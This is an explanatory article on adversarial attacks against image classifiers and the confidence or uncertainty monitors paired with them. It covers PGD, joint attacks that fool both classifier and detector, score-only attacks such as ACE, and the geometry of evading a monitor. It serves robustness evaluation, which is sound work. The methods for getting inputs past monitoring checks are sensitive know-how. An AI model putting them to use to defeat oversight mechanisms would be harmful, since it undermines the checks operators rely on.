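# Is a confidence or uncertainty measure harder to attack than the classifier it monitors?

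## What a classifier, a confidence score and an attack are

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a web page "phishing" or "legitimate". Classifiers make mistakes, so operators often pair one with a monitor, a second signal used to decide whether the system uses the classifier's answer. The monitor may be a confidence score with a cut-off. A confidence score is a number attached to each prediction and meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. An uncertainty score is the same thing with the sign reversed. The monitor may instead be a detector, a separate test that accepts an input or rejects it as manipulated. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a commercial phishing classifier that passes the pages it marks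 as uncertain to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers identified 100 that were built to fool the classifier.

An attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted must get past both the classifier and the monitor, and defenders have argued that this makes the attack harder. Testing that argument requires defining the score, what the attacker may change and what counts as success.

### From logits to a label and a score

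Most modern classifiers are neural networks whose last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. For example, a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox might produce the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a cat. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the predicted label is "cat".

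The simplest confidence score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, which is 0.844 here. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline for detecting errors, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) still describes it as the canonical baseline. A common alternative is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and, with three classes, 1.10 when all are equally likely. For the cat photograph it is 0.52.

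Neither number is the chance that the answer is right. Exponentials grow fast, so a small change in the logits can change the probabilities a lot. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a top probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their classifier's wrong answers had an average top probability of 80%. The score was much better at ranking answers, with a randomly chosen right answer scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time.

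### The threshold

The operator picks a threshold τ, and the monitor accepts a prediction when its score is at least τ. The monitor would accept the cat photograph at τ = 0.8 but reject it at τ = 0.9. That rejection would be a false positive, because the classifier's answer is correct. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the monitor wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold stops more errors and attacks but also rejects more correct answers.

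*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) illustrates the trade-off between catching errors and rejecting correct answers. The study trained one classifier on CIFAR-10 and used 1,000 separate labelled images to choose an entropy threshold for the monitor. The classifier mislabelled 708 of 10,000 test images. The monitor accepted 84.8% of the test images (its coverage), and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong (its selective risk). These figures imply that the monitor caught about 530 of the 708 errors and rejected about 980 correct answers.

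Detectors face the same trade-off, and it is sometimes much worse. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested two detectors trained on examples of manipulated images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset the detectors' designers had made no claims about, catching 70% of manipulated images meant rejecting 40% of ordinary ones.

Gogulapati's threshold has a statistical guarantee on the error rate, but the guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source as the images used to set the threshold. An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing the input.

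### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to an ordinary input x but that the classifier labels differently. A targeted attack aims for a wrong class the attacker picked in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class.

"Close" needs a distance. For images, researchers mostly use two:

- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value.
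- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add them up, take the root.

The L∞ and L2 distances can disagree about which of two changes to an image is larger. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 0.03 gives an L∞ distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 1.66. Shifting a single number by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 on both measures, so the second change is much larger by L∞ but much smaller by L2. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance the attacker may use, so a value of ε is meaningful only if the distance measure is specified.

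Some limit is necessary, because an attacker with no limit could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. The commonly used limits are artificial, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that they match real threats poorly. They defend these limits by arguing that a system that fails under such a narrow attack will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

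### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find an adversarial example within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the benchmark attack. PGD requires a loss, a number that is high when the classifier does badly. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log of the probability given to the correct class. For the cat photograph, this is −log 0.844 = 0.17. For an L∞ budget, the procedure is as follows.

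1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, that is, how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases. At the level of the logits the gradient here is −0.156 for cat, +0.114 for dog and +0.042 for fox, so the loss rises when the cat logit falls and the other two rise. The chain rule carries these slopes back through the network to the pixels.
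3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project: pull back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original, and any that has left the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y)), where y is the correct label and Π is the projection. Suppose ε = 0.03, α = 0.0075 and one pixel value starts at 0.500. Four steps upward bring it to 0.530. A fifth would take it to 0.5375, and the projection returns it to 0.530. For an L2 budget the attacker scales the whole gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the total change until its length is at most ε. (The procedure climbs the loss here, but the name "descent" has stuck.)

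*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a recent study of how the attack moves, uses typical settings of 20 steps, each a quarter of ε. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a small number of steps, and when they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were nearly alike. But *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that an accurate estimate of robustness may take thousands of steps. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker stopped too early or followed a useless gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often.

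### Three attacks

PGD can optimize any quantity that has a usable gradient, so an attacker can use it to target the label, the confidence score, or both. The table shows what each attack could do to the cat photograph under a threshold of 0.8. The logits after each attack are invented for illustration.

| | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Label | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | cat | accepts |
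| Score-only attack | 3.5, 2.3, 1.0 | 0.723, 0.218, 0.059 | cat | rejects |
| Label attack | 2.9, 3.1, 1.0 | 0.422, 0.515, 0.063 | dog | rejects |
| Joint attack | 2.0, 4.0, 1.0 | 0.114, 0.844, 0.042 | dog | accepts |

A label attack makes the classifier answer wrongly but isn't designed to evade the monitor. In the table, the attack only just succeeds, so the probabilities for cat and dog are close together and the monitor flags the input. Defenders have this case in mind when they hope that uncertainty will expose an attack. A label attack that changes the input more than necessary can produce a wrong answer with high confidence, and so evade the monitor even though it wasn't designed to.

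A score-only attack changes the confidence score but not the predicted label. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents one for image classifiers that can either lower or raise the score. In the table, the attack lowers the score of a correct answer, so the system discards it. Suppose instead that the classifier mistakes a photograph of a dog for a cat, with logits 3.0, 2.2 and 1.0. The top probability is 0.631, and the monitor rejects the answer. If an attacker shifts the logits to 4, 2 and 1, the score rises to 0.844 and the monitor accepts the mistake. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) calls attacks that lower the score underconfidence attacks and those that raise it overconfidence attacks. Underconfidence attacks waste the time of whoever handles the rejected cases,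 while overconfidence attacks make the accepted answers untrustworthy.

A joint attack makes the classifier's answer wrong and gets it accepted. When the monitor is a detector, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that the classifier must output the attacker's label and the detector's score must stay below the threshold for flagging an input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows one gradient at a time, so the attacker has to combine both aims into a single loss or alternate between them.

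### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. At the lowest, the attacker has the classifier but doesn't know that a monitor exists. This attacker runs an ordinary label attack, which might stop at "dog" with a probability of 0.515, and the monitor detects it. At the middle level, the attacker knows what kind of monitor is in place and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its parameters. The attacker usually trains a substitute monitor on similar data and attacks that, and the result often carries over to the real one. At the highest level, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the monitor, including their parameters.

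For some monitors, the top two levels of attacker knowledge are nearly the same. If the monitor uses the classifier's maximum softmax probability, anyone with the classifier's weights can compute it, so the defender can hide only the threshold. An attacker who does not know that the threshold is, say, 0.8 can still push the wrong answer's probability as high as the budget allows.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must get past. Carlini and colleagues think only tests against adaptive attacks count, and call success against an unaware attacker a "bare-minimum". Their reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a defender should assume the design will leak and rely only on small secrets that are easy to replace, such as a key. But an adaptive attack can be too weak to expose a defence's flaws. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*,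 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

### What "harder" can mean

A monitor can make an attack harder in at least four ways, and each has its own measurement.

An attack is harder if it needs a larger change to the input. To measure this, the tester finds the smallest change that succeeds against the classifier alone and the smallest that succeeds with the monitor in place, then compares their sizes.

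"Harder to attack" can mean that attacks have a lower success rate at a fixed budget. The tester fixes ε and counts how often the attack works. For a joint attack, the count means little unless the false positive rate is also fixed, since a monitor that rejects everything defeats every attack. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore report success with the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary inputs, and again at 50%, which they treat as an extreme upper bound. Score-only attacks do not fit this measure well. Galil and El-Yaniv count their attack as partly successful if even one wrong answer scores higher than one right answer, and they measure the damage by selective risk.

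One attack can be harder than another because it takes more computation or more queries. The attack by Bryniarski and colleagues took a few minutes on a single graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for the larger ImageNet photographs. An attacker without the classifier's weights has to query it instead, sending inputs and watching the outputs. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees only the label needs many more queries than one who also sees the confidence values. Showing users a confidence score can therefore reduce the number of queries needed to attack the classifier.

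*More knowledge.* The monitor may stop attackers who are unaware of it and fail against those who have studied it.

A monitor can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Carlini and Wagner tested a network that other researchers had retrained to sort manipulated handwritten digits into a class of their own. The network flagged 98.5% of the adversarial examples made by an attacker who did not know about the retraining. But the retraining did not lower the success rate of a fully informed attacker with an unlimited budget, which stayed at 100%, and it raised the average L2 distance by only about a tenth, from 2.05 to 2.26.

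The answer also depends on the attack. Every successful joint attack is also a successful label attack, so the smallest change that achieves a joint attack is at least as large as the smallest that achieves a label attack. With maximum softmax probability and any threshold above 0.5, such as 0.8, an attacker can always get a correct answer rejected with a smaller change than it takes to fool the classifier. To turn "cat" into "dog", the image has to pass through a point where the two classes tie, and at a tie neither can have a probability above 0.5. Just before that point, the label is still "cat" but the score is already below the threshold. This argument doesn't apply to the overconfidence attack, which has to raise the score of a wrong answer, so the size of the change needed there has to be measured.

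## Why two targets should be harder than one

### The argument and who has relied on it

The strongest form of the argument for monitoring is that a joint attack needs both a wrong answer and acceptance by the monitor, and these requirements conflict. On this view, adversarial examples lie in regions where the classifier has seen little data, so a good uncertainty score should be high there, and any change that pushes an input across the class boundary should also raise the score. If the conflict is severe enough, no change within the perturbation budget meets both requirements.

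Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017) wrote in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling* that a good uncertainty estimate could "in principle" overcome adversarial examples. Their score models the logits that each class usually produces, and confidence is high when an input's logits fit one class much better than the others. They made an adversarial version of each image in the ImageNet validation set and counted how often confidence rose. It rose on 5,795 images with softmax and on 2,214 with their score. But the attack was designed only to change the label and stopped soon after doing so, so they did not test the score against an attack that also tried to keep confidence high.

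Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to the classifier's internal layers. They argued that the inputs that fool both networks are a "(small) subset" of those that fool the classifier. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) extended the idea to uncertainty, arguing that few solutions remain if an attack must reach the target class and also leave several uncertainty measures unchanged. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, noted that researchers largely considered detection the easier task, but proved that the two tasks are equivalent up to the computation required and a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

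### What the subset argument proves

A label attack needs an allowed change to the image that makes the classifier wrong, while a joint attack needs one that also gets the monitor to accept the wrong answer. Any change that works for the joint attack therefore works for the label attack too, so at any budget, the best joint attack succeeds on no more images than the best label attack. This holds for every classifier, monitor and distance measure, as long as adding the monitor doesn't change the classifier.

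However, A ∩ B can equal A, in which case the monitor adds nothing. Metzen and colleagues' claim that the intersection is "small" is therefore a separate one that needs measurements to support it.

The argument also assumes that a wrong answer has to pass both checks, which is not true of every system with two components. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a detector of radio jamming in industrial wireless networks. A small first stage on the sensor selects signals for a larger second stage to examine, so a signal that evades the first stage never reaches the second. At the largest budget, one learned attack got 57.9% of one type of jamming signal past the system by suppressing the signal energy that the first stage detects. *CITADEL* argues that this is harmless because such a weakened signal could not disrupt the link.

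The argument does not cover score-only attacks, which leave the label unchanged and so do not need a member of A. Adding a monitor creates an opportunity for these attacks, because changing the score of a correct answer achieves nothing unless a monitor acts on that score. Ledda and colleagues found that attacks on uncertainty alone moved the uncertainty more effectively than attacks that also had to cause a wrong answer. The subset argument predicts this too, because an attacker with one fewer requirement has more changes to choose from.

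### Multiplying the probabilities

In a bolder version of the argument, the classifier and the detector are assumed to fail independently, so their failure rates can be multiplied. For example, if label attacks succeed on 90% of images and the detector misses 10% of attacked images, a joint attack should succeed on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of images.

This product should use the detector's miss rate among the attacks that fooled the classifier, which Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) call conditional evasion in *A Few Large Shifts*. Multiplying it by the label attack's success rate gives the joint success rate without assuming independence. For a fixed batch of attacked images, using the overall miss rate instead barely changes the result in this example, because the joint rate cannot exceed the overall miss rate of 10%. So 9% is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who does not know about the detector.

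The 9% figure is a poor estimate for an adaptive attacker. The 10% miss rate describes inputs from an attack that targets only the label, whereas an adaptive attacker also searches for inputs that the detector accepts. Suppose that each new attempt on the same image had an independent 9% chance of passing both checks, and that the attacker could test attempts on a private copy of the system. Ten attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%, and fifty attempts with probability 99%. An attacker with gradients can do better than repeated guessing by using the detector's gradient to correct failed attempts. Success then depends much less on the share of wrong inputs that the detector accepts than on whether a suitable change exists within the budget and the search can find it.

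Metzen and colleagues saw the difference in tests on CIFAR-10. When the attacker ignored the detector and pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, the detector told ordinary from attacked images with more than 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They then had the attacker try to fool both, with an adjustable weight on fooling the detector. At two of the weights, the detector fell close to guessing while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. A detector they trained against such combined attacks stayed above 70% accuracy at every weight, though they tested it only on the kind of attack it had trained on.

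Correlated errors matter more when a defender combines several monitors. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same attacks. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues combined three detectors that had not been designed to work together. Adaptive attacks evaded all three with a change only slightly larger than the strongest detector alone required. Adversarial examples built against one defence often worked against others.

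He et al. also attacked feature squeezing, a detector that compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies. On CIFAR-10, fooling the plain classifier took an average L2 change of 0.214. Fooling it on copies with fewer colours took 0.945, and fooling it on smoothed copies took 0.205. The full detector, which combines both simplifications, was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

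One reason for shared errors is that models trained on the same data learn to rely on some of the same patterns, so a change that disturbs a pattern can mislead several models at once. Earlier work cited in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarial examples transfer more often between models whose loss gradients point in similar directions. *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that the gradients of VGG-16, a convolutional network, and those of three networks of other designs were more than 90 degrees apart on 45% to 52% of CIFAR-10 test images, about as often as unrelated directions would be. Such conflicts were usually rarer between VGG-16 and other convolutional networks. A monitor built on a very different model may therefore make more independent errors, but many monitors, including the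 maximum softmax probability and Metzen and colleagues' detector, use the classifier's own outputs or internal features.

### A geometric example

A simplified case shows how the size of a joint attack depends on the conflict between the two goals. Assume that the class boundary and the monitor's rejection boundary are both flat, and measure changes by L2 distance, scaled so that the smallest label attack has length 1. Then define:

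- w, the unit vector that points straight at the class boundary;
- v, the unit vector along which the monitor becomes more accepting fastest;
- ρ = w · v, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they agree, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed;
- s, the distance from the clean input to the rejection boundary, with s ≥ 0 because the monitor accepts the clean input.

A change δ is a joint attack if w · δ ≥ 1 and v · δ ≥ −s. We can find the shortest such change in three steps.

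1. The shortest label attack is δ = w. It moves the input by ρ along v. If s ≥ −ρ, the monitor still accepts, and the joint attack also has length 1.
2. If s < −ρ, the attacker has to compensate. Write v = ρw + √(1−ρ²) u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to w. Moving along u appeases the monitor without affecting the label. For δ = w + tu, we have v · δ = ρ + t√(1−ρ²). Setting this equal to −s gives t = −(s+ρ)/√(1−ρ²).
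3. No other change is shorter. Since ρ is negative here, going further along w would make the monitor more suspicious and require a larger t. Moving perpendicular to both w and v would add length without helping. By Pythagoras, the length is √(1+t²), or

√(1 + (s+ρ)²/(1−ρ²)).

| Cosine ρ | Length if s = 0 | Length if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| −0.762 | 1.54 | 1.08 |
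| −0.95 | 3.20 | 1.75 |

The value −0.762 is the median that Yun and colleagues measured for part of their detector, on images that had already fooled the classifier. It raises the length by only 54% when the clean input is on the verge of rejection, and by 8% when s is 0.5, even though the conflict looks severe. On clean images their median was −0.031, which in this example adds less than 0.1%.

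The first row applies to *CITADEL*, where the gradients of the two stages were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.007. Perpendicular directions do not conflict, since moving along one does not affect the other goal, so this cosine does not support *CITADEL*'s conclusion that "no single δ can serve both". The attacker in that setting does start at a disadvantage, because both stages flag the jamming signal. If each stage alone required a change of length 1, combining the two perpendicular changes would satisfy both with a change of length √2, about 1.41.

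The measured results also weaken the case that a conflict between the two targets protects the system. In the second stage, a classifier and an anomaly detector work in parallel, so an attacker faces two targets. A gradient attack on both made the classifier call 2.3% of the hardest jamming signals harmless, and the anomaly detector caught about three quarters of those, leaving 0.57% undetected. Most of the protection came from the classifier. When the gradient attack targeted both stages of the system, it never succeeded, but an attack that used only queries got 4.4% of the same type of signal through with 5,000 queries per signal. The gradient attack had therefore missed changes that would have worked.

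A conflict can still rule out joint attacks at a given budget. With ρ = −0.762 and s = 0, any budget between 1 and 1.54 allows a label attack but no joint attack. *KoALA* (2025) proves such a result for a detector that compares the labels given by two scoring rules. Under four assumptions, no change can make the two labels agree on a wrong answer, but this is guaranteed only when the clean image and the budget satisfy an inequality.

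Real networks differ from the flat picture in ways that can help or hinder the attacker. They have many wrong classes, so the attacker can pick the one least likely to trigger the monitor. Their boundaries curve, so the directions w and v change along the way, and a search that follows local gradients may get stuck.

The maximum softmax probability shows how much curvature can matter. With two classes, the direction that flips the label is also the one that lowers confidence, so ρ = −1 at the clean input. Under the flat model, no joint attack exists if s is below 1. But confidence starts to rise again once the label has flipped. Suppose the correct logit leads by 2 and its lead falls by 2 per unit of distance. The label flips at distance 1. To reach a confidence threshold of 0.8, the wrong logit must lead by log 4, about 1.39, which happens at distance 1.69. Ledda and colleagues describe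 a similar pattern for uncertainty computed from many predictions, which grows while the answer flips and falls as the wrong class becomes dominant.

### When a second signal adds information

A monitor can help only if it captures information missing from the classifier's output. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied this for a score that measures how stable a prediction is under small, harmless edits. They applied six edits to each image, including a 2-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. The score averages how often the label stays the same and how little the top probability changes.

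An edit can flip the label only if it moves the logits by a Euclidean distance of at least the gap between the top two logits divided by √2. For the cat photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, the gap is 2, so the logits must move by at least 1.41. The classifier's output already shows this gap, so consistency can add information only if the edits move correct and incorrect predictions with the same logits differently.

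On ordinary images, the size of the logit movement hardly helps to separate right from wrong answers among predictions with similar gaps. Kalita and Singh found that it did so with an AUROC of only 0.515. The AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random pair of cases, one right and one wrong, in the correct order, and 0.5 is chance. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, the consistency score detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.819, against 0.876 for the maximum softmax probability. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

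Label attacks reversed the ranking. Kalita and Singh ran PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks without using the consistency score in the attack. With a budget of 2/255 per pixel value, consistency separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. At 8/255, the figures were 0.73 and 0.02. An AUROC of 0.02 means that attacked images almost always received higher confidence than clean ones, the opposite of what the strong form of the argument assumes. Here the edits partly undo the attack and reveal a weakness that is not visible in the logits.

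Kalita and Singh then tested a 20-step adaptive attack on four of the networks. The attack optimized for both a wrong label and stability under the edits, and they tried three weights on stability.

| Weight on stability | Labels changed at 4/255 | Detection AUROC at 4/255 | Labels changed at 8/255 | Detection AUROC at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
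| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

At a weight of 5, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, so the detector failed completely as a test for manipulation. But more than 90% of those images kept their original label, so the joint attack failed on most of them. A weight of 1 is more worrying for a defender, because most labels changed and detection was weak. The AUROC does not measure how many images were both mislabelled and accepted, because it covers all thresholds and includes attacked images that kept their label. Kalita and Singh note that a stronger or differently weighted attack might avoid the trade-off, and they do not claim that the score is robust.

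## Attacks that change only the confidence score

Kalita and Singh's adaptive attack had to trade off changing the label against keeping the consistency score high. An attacker who doesn't try to change the label avoids this trade-off.

### Why a smaller change can be enough

A classifier divides inputs into decision regions, one for each label. A label attack has to push the input across the border of its region, while a score-only attack moves it within the region. Moving towards the border usually lowers the confidence, and moving away usually raises it. This is why, when the confidence score is the maximum softmax probability and the rejection threshold is above 0.5, it takes a smaller change to get a correctly classified input rejected than to get it misclassified.

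An attacker who only wants to spoil the ranking of answers by confidence doesn't have to reach the threshold. If a right answer has a confidence of 0.80 and a wrong one 0.60, lowering the first by 0.11 and raising the second by 0.11 reverses their order. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that a label attack, by contrast, fails unless it crosses the decision boundary.

Score-only attacks are also harder to notice because they don't change the classifier's accuracy. An operator who regularly checks accuracy will see it fall under a label attack.

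### Measuring damage to the ranking

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers) against coverage (the share of answers accepted) as the threshold varies. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

Suppose a classifier gives five answers with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, and only the last is wrong. The table shows the selective risk at each coverage before an attack, after an attack that moves the wrong answer up one place in the confidence ranking, and after one that moves it to the top.

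| Answers accepted | Coverage | No attack | Up one place | Up to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| AURC | | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

The classifier's accuracy is 80% in all three cases. Swapping just two neighbouring answers more than doubles the AURC.

The AURC also depends on the classifier's error rate e, so the values for a random order and the worst order are useful references. On a large test set, a random order gives an AURC of about e, because any accepted group then has the same expected error rate. The worst order puts all the errors first, so selective risk is 1 up to a coverage of e, and e/c at any larger coverage c. The area under that curve is e + e·log(1/e), which is 0.52 for an error rate of 20%.

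### How ACE works

Galil and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), takes as input an image x, its true label y, the classifier, the confidence score κ and a step size ε.

1. Find the label ŷ that the classifier gives to x. Compute the gradient of the confidence in ŷ with respect to every pixel value, and keep only the signs: η = sign(∇κ(x, ŷ)).
2. Compare ŷ with the true label. If the classifier is right, form x − εη, which lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, form x + εη, which raises it.
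3. Run the classifier on the changed image. If the label is still ŷ, return this image and stop.
4. If the label has changed, shrink ε (by half in the experiments) and go back to step 2, starting again from the original image.
5. If no attempt has kept the label after a set number of tries (15 in the experiments), return the original image.

Suppose that ACE attacks the photograph of a cat with logits 4, 2 and 1, and that a step of 0.005 changes the logits to 2.9, 3.1 and 1.0, which turns the label into "dog". ACE then shrinks the step to 0.0025. If the logits change in proportion to the step, they are now 3.45, 2.55 and 1.0. The label is "cat" again, but the confidence has fallen from the original 0.844 to 0.670, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 rejects the answer.

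Because of this check, ACE cannot change the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input. But halving can shrink the step more than necessary. For example, an image that could have kept its label with a step of 0.0049 gets a step of only 0.0025. ACE also computes the gradient once, whereas PGD recomputes it after every step. Galil and El-Yaniv expect an iterated version that shrinks the step more gradually to do more damage, so their results understate what a score-only attack can achieve.

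An attacker without the classifier's weights can compute the gradient on a substitute network or group of networks. The attacker queries the real classifier only to learn its label for the original image and to check that the attack hasn't changed that label.

### Results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. The attacker had the network's weights in the white-box tests and used a proxy made of ten ResNet50 networks in the black-box tests. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns follow from each network's error rate and the formulas above.

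| Network | Accuracy | No attack | White-box, ε = 0.0005 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 291.5 | 553.3 | 300.9 | 223 | 558 |
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 456.6 | 240 | 582 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 261.0 | 521.6 | 359.7 | 229 | 566 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 361.7 | 572.3 | 298.2 | 265 | 617 |
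| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 377.3 | 624.8 | 317.8 | 282 | 638 |

At ε = 0.005, the white-box attack on EfficientNetB0 came within 1% of the worst possible ranking, with accuracy unchanged. An operator who accepted only the most confident 20% of answers would have received almost nothing but errors. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in these tests, so a step of 0.005 is about 1.3 on a 0-to-255 brightness scale. ACE's average step after shrinking was 0.0026, about half of ε.

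With a tenth of that budget, all five networks ranked their answers worse than chance. However, a change of 0.0005 is an eighth of one brightness level, and an ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the image would erase the attack. The attack threatens systems that let the attacker feed numbers directly into the network.

The black-box attack needed larger changes and usually did less damage. The rise from 69.9 to 456.6 for ResNet50 is the attacker's best case, because the proxy had the same design as the target. The other four networks ended between 298 and 360, which is still worse than a random order.

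For VGG16 under the black-box attack, selective risk was higher with a budget of ε = 0.005 than with the larger budget of ε = 0.05 at coverages above 60%, which an operator might choose. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a single large step may move some images past the point where the gradient is useful. The AURC does not show this reversal because it averages over all coverages.

Averaging several networks gave some protection. An ensemble of five ResNet50 networks used the mean softmax probability as its confidence score. A black-box attack with ε = 0.05 raised the ensemble's AURC from 63.8 to 290.8 when the proxy consisted of other architectures, and to 381 when it consisted of other ResNet50 networks. In white-box tests, averaging helped at a small attack budget but hardly helped at a larger one. At ε = 0.0005, AURC reached 269 for a single ResNet50, 154.8 for five and 133.7 for ten. At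 ε = 0.005, it reached 555.4, 523.3 and 510.5, respectively.

### Reaching the monitor through the softmax score

A monitor may use a score other than the softmax probability. The attacker can then follow the gradient of that score (a direct attack), or follow the gradient of the softmax probability and hope that the monitor's score changes with it (an indirect attack). Galil and El-Yaniv compared the two attacks on SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output, the selector, that learns which inputs to accept.

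A SelectiveNet based on VGG16 and trained on CIFAR-10 had a selective risk (the error rate on accepted inputs) of 0.67% at 77.8% coverage without an attack. At ε = 0.005, the direct attack on the selector raised this to 7.72%, and the indirect attack through softmax raised it to 8.29%. The network mislabelled 6.46% of all test images, so under either attack the accepted answers had a higher error rate than the full test set without selection.

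The network made 646 errors on the 10,000 test images. At these rates, the selector accepted about 52 of them before the attack, about 600 after the direct attack, and about 645 after the indirect attack. These figures hold coverage fixed, which amounts to resetting the threshold after the attack. An operator who kept the old threshold might also see coverage change.

The same comparison on Monte Carlo dropout gave mixed results. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times, each time switching off randomly chosen parts (dropout), and computes uncertainty from the collected predictions. Most of these tests used the entropy of the average prediction. The direct attack followed the gradient of that entropy, while the indirect attack used the softmax probability from one run with dropout off. The table gives AURC × 1,000 at ε = 0.005 in the white-box setting.

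| Network and number of runs | No attack | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, 30 runs | about 95 | 587.6 | 622.9 |
| MobileNetV2, 10 runs | about 95 | 587.9 | 625.6 |
| VGG16, 30 runs | about 86 | 433.9 | 502.9 |
| VGG16, 10 runs | about 87 | 521.2 | 408.0 |

The indirect attack did more damage than the direct one in three of the four cases. It also did more damage when Galil and El-Yaniv measured uncertainty by the variance of the predictions, raising MobileNetV2's AURC to 624.3, compared with 453.2 for the direct attack. In the black-box setting, where they used only the indirect attack, dropout was slightly more resistant than plain softmax. At ε = 0.05, VGG16's AURC rose to 261.1 with 30 dropout runs, compared with 298.2 without dropout.

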